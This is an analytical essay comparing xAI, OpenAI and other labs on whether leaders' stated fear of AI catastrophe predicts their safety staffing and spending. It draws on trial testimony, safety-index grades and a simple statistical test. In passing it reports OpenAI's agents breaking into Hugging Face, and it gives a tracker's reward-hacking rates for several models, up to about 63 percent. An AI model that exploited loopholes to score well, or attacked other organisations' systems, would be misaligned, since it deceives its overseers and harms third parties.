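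Musk's testimony gives some support to the view that he sees himself as the safeguard. "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," he said in court, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decisions when they weren't obvious to others, according to Fortune (2026). As the defendant, Altman had a strong reason to make Musk look domineering, but Musk acknowledged that his 2017 plan for a for-profit OpenAI would have given him sole control at first. He said this was standard practice and would soon have changed as investors joined.

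The wish to be first explains why a leader who fears AI would build it, but not why he would hire so few people to make it safe. Thirty safety employees at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of what SpaceX's AI segment spent on capital equipment in 2025. xAI could have afforded them without slowing its AI development.

This explanation accounts for the small team only if Musk also believes that having him in charge makes much of the work of safety staff unnecessary. In the model, the risk would then fall as xAI gets ahead, even if s stays the same. He would see spending on Grok's capabilities as safety spending, and hiring safety researchers as a distraction.

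Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if people are bound to lose control of AI, it is hard to see why it matters who builds it. One possible answer is that a company could shape an AI's values before losing control of it, and Musk may think he would choose better values than his competitors. However, learning how to give an AI lasting good values is a large part of alignment research, so a leader with this plan should want more of that research.

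Musk also said in court that xAI probably wouldn't be the first to reach AGI. He had a legal reason to play down xAI as a competitor, and he said it months before buying Cursor. But if he meant it, he was relying on a safeguard he expected to fail.

If Musk cares most about being first, xAI's safety team would stay small while the company is behind and grow if it takes the lead. This prediction can't be tested yet because xAI hasn't led. OpenAI was widely seen as the leader in 2023, but its managers still refused the Superalignment team's requests for more chips.

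### Other theories of how to make AI safe

A leader may want to prevent catastrophe but disagree with safety researchers about how. Since founding xAI, Musk has argued that the safest AI would seek the truth and be intensely curious about the universe. He thinks such an AI would want humanity to survive because a world with people is more interesting than one without them.

If Musk is right, the engineers who make Grok more truthful are doing the most important safety work, and a separate safety team matters less. This could also explain why he reportedly saw some safety measures as censorship. On his theory, a filter that stops a chatbot from stating an unpopular fact would make the chatbot more dangerous. In court, Savitt suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such material "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist".

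An AI could understand people perfectly and have no wish to keep them alive. Scientists find many animals interesting without giving them control over their own lives. Curiosity might even lead an AI to experiment on people. Musk's theory also needs a way to ensure that the AI cares what happens to people.

xAI's own standards are a further reason for doubt. A company that relied on truthfulness to prevent extinction should have exceptionally strict tests for it and plenty of people working on them. xAI's December 2025 framework instead allows a model to be dishonest in up to almost half the cases on a public honesty test. Musk may believe the theory, but xAI doesn't seem to have spent much on putting it into practice.

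Altman has favoured learning from deployment. OpenAI releases increasingly capable models, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next release. The reasoning is that researchers can't foresee every problem in a laboratory, and that this approach gives society time to adapt. A leader who believes this would spend heavily on testing and monitoring current models and much less on theories about models that don't exist yet.

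That matches OpenAI's shift towards testing current models after Superalignment closed, and its 2026 spending on monitoring agents. Kolter's 200 people also include several groups that deal with products already in use.

Learning from deployment makes sense for mistakes that people can survive and correct. The damage was limited when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the company could strengthen its monitoring afterward. It couldn't learn in the same way from a model that helped someone release a deadly virus or permanently escaped human control. Learning from deployment is therefore a weak reason to neglect research on rare, irreversible failures.

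### Would more safety staff achieve much?

A leader might believe that catastrophe is likely and that safety researchers can do almost nothing about it. In the model, this belief corresponds to a very small k, which affects hiring unevenly. The table below again assumes that the leader puts the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, values the loss at $100 billion and pays $1 million per employee.

| Remaining risk that each employee removes | Best number of employees |
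|---|---|
| About 10% (k = 0.1) | 69 |
| About 1% (k = 0.01) | 461 |
| About 0.1% (k = 0.001) | 2,303 |
| About 0.01% (k = 0.0001) | 0 |

A leader who is somewhat pessimistic about safety research has a reason to hire more people, because the company needs more of them to reduce the risk by the same amount. A leader who is pessimistic enough, though, should hire nobody. Two leaders who agree about how likely extinction is and what is at stake could therefore make opposite decisions because one thinks safety research is difficult and the other thinks it is hopeless.

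Musk's remarks about being unable to stop AI and hoping it will be nice to people sound close to hopeless. So does the comment Kim attributes to Ba, that AI will kill everyone anyway.

Yet even a leader who thought a superintelligence couldn't be controlled would have had useful work for more safety staff. Filtering out requests for help with biological weapons, for example, doesn't require knowing how to control a superintelligence. xAI also released Grok 4 without a timely safety report and later broke its own safety policy. A few more people with some authority could probably have prevented both failures.

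A leader who had given up on safety research but still wanted to prevent extinction would presumably try something else, such as slowing AI down. Musk has partly done this by supporting calls for a slowdown in 2023 and 2026. In his deposition, he said he signed the 2023 pause letter because "it seemed like a good idea" and denied doing so because he had just incorporated an AI company. But he has kept buying chips and companies to speed up xAI, which is hard to explain by pessimism about safety research alone.

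OpenAI's leaders may have made a more limited judgement of this kind, that Superalignment's research would achieve little so long before the AI it was meant for existed, and that testing current models was a better use of staff. That view is defensible, but in 2023 OpenAI had described the research as urgent enough to deserve a fifth of the compute it had secured.

### Do competitors and investors punish safety spending?

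On April 29, Savitt asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, and Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt then asked, "So xAI suffers from that safety risk?" and Musk replied, "Yes."

This admission is important because Musk had also told the court that the people building AGI should be free from having to make money for investors. But he didn't say that the profit motive had led xAI to hire fewer safety staff, and Savitt doesn't appear to have got him to explain further. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, and the rules on what companies may say before an offering gave Musk a reason not to elaborate. When asked why xAI wasn't a charity, he said that "for profit companies can be socially beneficial".

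Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage over its competitors. If a company believes that, a month's delay for safety testing could cost it far more than the testers' salaries. In the model, the delay would raise c and reduce the best amount of safety work.

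OpenAI has faced pressure to raise money since its early years. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* argues that the founders' fear of one organisation controlling AGI drove them to seek money from investors. Their concern about AI may have left the company dependent on people who wanted a return.

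Commercial pressure explains a shortage of compute better than a shortage of staff. Every chip that Superalignment received in 2023 was one that OpenAI couldn't use to improve or sell ChatGPT, so managers had a commercial reason to refuse the team's requests. But xAI's investors would hardly have noticed a few dozen more salaries, and they couldn't have overruled Musk anyway.

If competition were the main obstacle, companies should spend more on safety once their competitors have to do the same. The White House accord may provide a partial test, because OpenAI and xAI have both signed it. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that the pressure is weaker than executives fear, because investors reportedly still offered the company money at a higher valuation. But OpenAI was already a market leader, and a delay might hurt a smaller company more.

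### When the leader's concern doesn't reach the budget

The people who divide up staff and chips may not share the leader's fears, or may have no reason to act on them. For instance, a research manager whose bonus depends on releasing a model by June has good reason to assign an engineer to the model team, even if the chief executive worries about extinction. Spending would then depend almost entirely on the manager's p and θ, rather than the chief executive's.

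Delegation is one possible explanation, and there is evidence for it at both companies. OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests for compute, and at xAI, Kim claims that Ba ignored Musk's instructions on safety testing. But both leaders could have checked what was happening, so this explanation becomes less convincing the longer a shortage lasts.

If this explanation is right, safety work should increase quickly when the leader takes a personal interest. The Hugging Face break-in shook Altman, and OpenAI responded quickly, which fits. But his managers had also just learned that OpenAI's agents could attack other companies, so they may not have needed him to persuade them.

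### Which explanations fit each company?

At xAI, the best explanation is probably that Musk relies on his own control and ideas about good AI, and sees little use for a conventional safety team. This fits his testimony, his remarks to Cursor's staff and his dismissal of safety departments. It also explains why he didn't enlarge a safety team of two or three people when he had the power and money to do so. Investor pressure is a poor explanation, despite his admission in court, because more safety staff would have cost xAI so little.

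The evidence can't show whether Musk sincerely holds those ideas or uses them to justify what he wants to do anyway. In either case, he would race to catch up, praise truthful AI and spend little on safety staff. If Kim's account is right, Musk saw more value in safety testing than his public remarks suggest.

At OpenAI, competition for compute and research managers' priorities best explain why Superalignment received so little. Altman's preference for learning from deployment fits the later shift towards testing and monitoring current models. OpenAI's position relative to competitors explains little, because the shortage began while OpenAI was ahead.

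It is harder to tell whether Altman gave way to commercial pressure or didn't think the danger was great enough to justify the cost. He has called the odds of extinction "very low", and in the model a leader who put the odds at 0.1 percent and valued the loss at $100 billion would hire nobody to work on safety. Records of what he was told about Superalignment's compute requests, and how he answered, could help show which explanation is right.

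## Do xAI and OpenAI refute the idea that worried leaders spend more on safety?

xAI is a sound counterexample to the claim that more worried leaders always give safety a larger share, provided Musk means what he says. OpenAI is a weaker one, because nobody knows how worried Altman is, and because its safety effort looks small beside its promises but not obviously beside its competitors' efforts. Neither case can show whether worried leaders usually spend more. That would take a comparison across many companies, and most of the figures for one are missing.

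### Testing the three premises

A counterexample needs a leader who believes in the danger, controls the resources and still funds little safety work.

| Premise | xAI in 2025 | OpenAI in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader holds the belief | Probably | Unclear |
| The leader controls the allocation | Yes | Partly |
| The safety effort is thin by a fair comparison | Probably | Yes against its own pledge, unknown against competitors |

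The xAI case depends most on Musk's sincerity. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, concedes that when AI companies warn of disaster, people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture their regulators. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, still thinks the warnings should be taken seriously. These accusations fit Musk's recent warnings better than his early ones.

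A defender of the rule can't use Musk's tiny safety team as proof that he doesn't believe his own warnings. If a small safety budget always counted as proof of disbelief, any leader who underspent would be classed as unworried, and the rule would hold whatever companies did. Evidence of belief has to come from somewhere else, such as what a leader said before he had anything to gain from it.

The size of xAI's effort is also debatable. Its safety team was 1 to 1.5 percent of its technical employees, while by Kokotajlo's figures, OpenAI's AGI safety staff made up 0.9 to 1.8 percent of all its employees in September 2024. The ranges overlap, but xAI's share would be far lower as a percentage of its whole workforce, and Kokotajlo counted only one part of OpenAI's safety staff.

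xAI fell short of a standard it had accepted, too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed commitments to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of risk assessments, Nolan notes, and 14 months later it released Grok 4 without a report. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who was advising xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. The company therefore had some outside help that a headcount misses.

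A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. That may be partly because xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, but the finding matches what former employees had told reporters.

OpenAI's case is weak on the first premise, because Altman has called the odds of extinction "very low" and may have thought so in 2023. It is also weak on the third. Superalignment reportedly got far less compute than OpenAI had promised, but there are no comparable figures from competitors, so OpenAI could have broken its promise and still spent more on safety than they did.

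### Whose beliefs set the budget?

The people at OpenAI who seemed most worried about extinction, such as Leike and Sutskever, were asking for compute, while McGrew and Murati were among those deciding who got it. The case may therefore support a different version of the idea, in which safety spending depends on how worried the people allocating resources are, regardless of what the company's most famous people think.

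The board crisis of November 2023 is a rough test of that version. The worried researchers lost their most powerful allies as a result, and most of Kahn's sources said compute became harder to get afterwards, as one would expect if power matters. But the shortage may have begun earlier, and neither McGrew nor Murati is known to have said how likely they thought catastrophe was. They may have been as frightened as Leike but thought his research could wait.

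Worried employees can also change companies. Fortune (2025) cites Leike's move to Anthropic as a sign that its commitment to safety was attracting top researchers. If safety researchers prefer to work for leaders who share their fears, companies with worried leaders will fill their safety posts more easily. Those companies would then have larger safety teams even if every company had budgeted for the same number of posts.

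### What the other companies add

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the natural companies to compare with xAI and OpenAI, but the data on their safety staffing are poor. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers, and the published survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, reporting more than ten such staff.

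After the companies also refused to give her figures, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most about 3.4 percent. Anthropic had 119 of them.

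The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows and outsiders paid to find flaws through bug bounties, but it missed anyone whose public profile didn't reveal what they did. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and declined to provide better ones. Anthropic argued that it embeds safety work in all its key teams, which makes safety staff hard to count, as at OpenAI.

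For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number of full-time technical safety staff across the field, including nonprofits, at 604. Four companies could employ more than half that number only if the field had grown quickly or Glass.ai was counting many people whom a stricter definition would exclude, and probably both are true.

The table gives the best available figure for each company. The last column shows the company's overall grade in the institute's index in December 2025 and July 2026, with its latest score out of 4.3.

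| Company | Leader's stated view | Safety staff, date and method | Safety share | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome | 119, March 2026, Glass.ai's search of public profiles | Missing | C+, then C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Altman: "very low", no number | About 200, spring 2026, Kolter's testimony | Missing | C+, then C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis: odds missing | Missing | Missing | C, then C (2.01) |
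| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: odds missing | Missing | Missing | D, then D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Musk: 10–20% chance of annihilation | 2–3, most of 2025, unnamed former employees | 1–1.5% of technical staff | D, then F (0.65) |

Subtraction can't fill the gaps, because Kolter and Glass.ai counted by different rules. Glass.ai's total leaves 254 people for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and subtracting Kolter's 200 for OpenAI would leave a meaningless figure of about 50 for the other two.

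Other people's opinions can't fill the gaps in the second column either. Lila Ibrahim, who told Royle that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", doesn't run Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios. But he never controlled Meta's budget, and he now runs his own company.

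Only Amodei and Musk have given odds of catastrophe, and they run the companies with the best and worst grades in the table. On this evidence, a leader who thinks catastrophe is 10 or 20 percent likely may run the most careful company or one of the least careful. The comparison isn't exact, because Amodei's figure is for the future going "really, really badly" and Musk's is for annihilation.

### How far can the grades stand in for spending?

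With so many shares missing, the index is the best substitute, but it measures practices rather than spending. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, watermarks, user privacy and military contracts. A company could raise its grade by publishing documents it already has.

The grades are also a partly circular test of whether leaders' beliefs affect safety spending. One indicator covers how openly a company engages with extreme risks, and the reviewers criticised the leaders of the French company Mistral for downplaying them. A company may therefore get a better grade because its leader talks about catastrophe, which would make fear and safety appear to go together even if spending didn't change. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and xAI didn't.

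The section on existential safety is more relevant to catastrophic-risk work. Anthropic and OpenAI each got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six companies failed. xAI therefore got the same grade as Meta, whose leader isn't known to have given any odds. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so none of these grades reflects what OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

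Stuart Russell, one of the panel's seven reviewers, gave evidence for Musk's side against OpenAI. That connection would, if anything, have favoured xAI, which failed anyway. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so we can't tell whether the small gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is larger than the reviewers' disagreements.

A different yardstick gives a different order. In December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker of how AI models behave when they act as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these results for reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task:

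| Model | Company | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind does worse than xAI on this measure, but two of its other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is also Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, so OpenAI's first place on reward hacking needs independent confirmation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. A model's good behaviour also depends on much besides safety work, and it can't show how much that work cost.

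### Why five or seven companies prove so little

Suppose these problems went away and every company had a reliable rank for its leader's worry and for its safety effort. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n companies, with d the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is:

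ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The example below uses the index scores as a stand-in for effort. The order of the leaders is partly a guess, especially for the bottom three.

| Company | Rank by leader's worry | Rank by index score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 0.3, a weak relationship. If Musk is bluffing and is really the least worried of the five, xAI drops to fifth place for worry and the three companies below it move up one. The squared differences then add up to only 2, and ρ rises to 0.9, a nearly perfect relationship. The result therefore depends heavily on whether Musk's worry is judged to be sincere.

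Neither result would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, which requires that unrelated rankings produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, no more than 5 percent of the time. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 10 of those, or about 8 percent, give a correlation of 0.9 or more in one direction or the other. With five companies, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant.

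With seven companies, the correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, which is still a demanding threshold. If six companies followed belief-driven allocation perfectly and the seventh had the most worried leader and the smallest safety share, ρ would be 0.25, so a single company like xAI could hide a pattern that held in the other six.

Failing to find a significant correlation would therefore be weak evidence against the tendency. By a rough calculation, if the true correlation across AI companies were 0.5, a study of seven companies would miss it about four times in five. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 30 companies, and far fewer than that build models as capable as the ones at issue here.

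The companies aren't independent of one another either. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, Amodei left it to co-found Anthropic, and researchers move between the companies. A statistical test would treat each company as separate evidence and so overstate the strength of the evidence.

### Does spending move when the fear does?

Following one company over time avoids some of these difficulties, because leaders and legal forms vary less within a company than between companies. If the leader's estimate of extinction risk stays the same while safety effort falls and rises, the estimate can't explain those changes.

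Musk's estimate stayed between 10 and 20 percent from March 2024 to July 2026. During that period, xAI lost three senior safety leaders and then advertised for more staff. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth of eight companies in the index. By July it was seventh of nine, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Something other than his stated odds must account for those changes.

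The grade may have fallen more than the safety effort did. The institute had added an indicator for how companies handle major safety incidents, and the Grok image scandal came between the two editions. A company could lose marks on that indicator without dismissing anyone.

OpenAI's dedicated safety staff shrank in 2024, but its spending on safety almost certainly rose after the break-in of July 2026. Altman's private fear may have risen too, but his public statements about the odds of extinction don't show it.

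Meta's safety grade rose while xAI's fell, without any known alarm from Zuckerberg. Meta failed the first index in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. It then rose to D and D+. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. It also notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so regulation seems a more likely cause of Meta's improvement than greater concern about safety.

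Even Anthropic has changed its commitments, though its leader apparently remains as fearful as before. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of the companies cited what their competitors might do. By December, according to thezvi in *AI #197*, Amodei was describing steps that Anthropic had since taken on its own. These pledges don't measure safety spending, but a company whose leader fears catastrophe might have been expected to keep them.

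The histories of xAI and OpenAI are evidence against the idea that leaders' beliefs about extinction risk cause changes in safety effort, though those beliefs could still influence its usual level. A leader's fear could set a minimum for safety spending, with incidents, laws and competitors pushing spending above it. At xAI, that minimum would have been a safety staff of two or three people.

### Were the cases chosen because they are striking?

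xAI and OpenAI were chosen because they seem to contradict the idea, and how much that matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that worried leaders always spend more on safety, one sound counterexample refutes it, even if someone went looking for it.

The selection of these two companies is a serious problem for judging whether worried leaders tend to spend more on safety. A reporter who picked the two most embarrassing exceptions would write much the same article whether 90 of 100 companies spent in line with their leaders' fears or only 50 did, so readers couldn't tell how common exceptions were. Choosing Anthropic as a success story would mislead them in the same way.

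The real industry has far fewer than 100 companies, which weakens the objection a little. xAI and OpenAI are two of the five companies in the comparison above, so they make up a large part of the companies there are to study. But only xAI is a reasonably clear exception, and one exception in five is compatible with either a strong tendency or none.

The cases with the widest gap are also more likely to be ones where errors have widened it. Musk's highest figure and the lowest count of xAI's staff make the most memorable pair, but both could be wrong. A fairer study would include every company that meets a rule set in advance, such as having models above a certain level of ability, and use the same figures for each.

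### The hypothesis that survives

What is known about both companies fits a narrower hypothesis, that a more worried leader tends to give safety a larger share of staff and compute if he thinks safety research can reduce the danger. The hypothesis also requires that the people who allocate staff and compute share his concern or have to answer to him for neglecting safety.

xAI seems to fail the first condition, since Musk appears to put more faith in his own control and in truth-seeking AI than in safety researchers. Superalignment's treatment suggests that OpenAI failed the second. But fitting these cases is no evidence for the hypothesis, because the conditions come from the cases. With enough conditions, any hypothesis can survive anything. It needs a test on facts that nobody used to construct it.

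OpenAI may provide a test of the idea that worried leaders spend more on safety. It named Mia Glaese as the head of its alignment work in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, and she has run both research and safety since July 2026. If she is more worried than her predecessors and thinks alignment research works, the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to alignment research should rise, even in a year without a break-in. For now, neither her estimate of the risk nor that share is known.

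Anthropic could settle more by publishing the two numbers needed to calculate its safety share. Amodei has given high odds of catastrophe, and he presumably thinks safety research helps, since his company funds a good deal of it. If Anthropic's safety share were no larger than that of a competitor with a calmer leader, that would count against the narrower hypothesis too. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, but calculating their share requires a reliable count of everyone else who works there.
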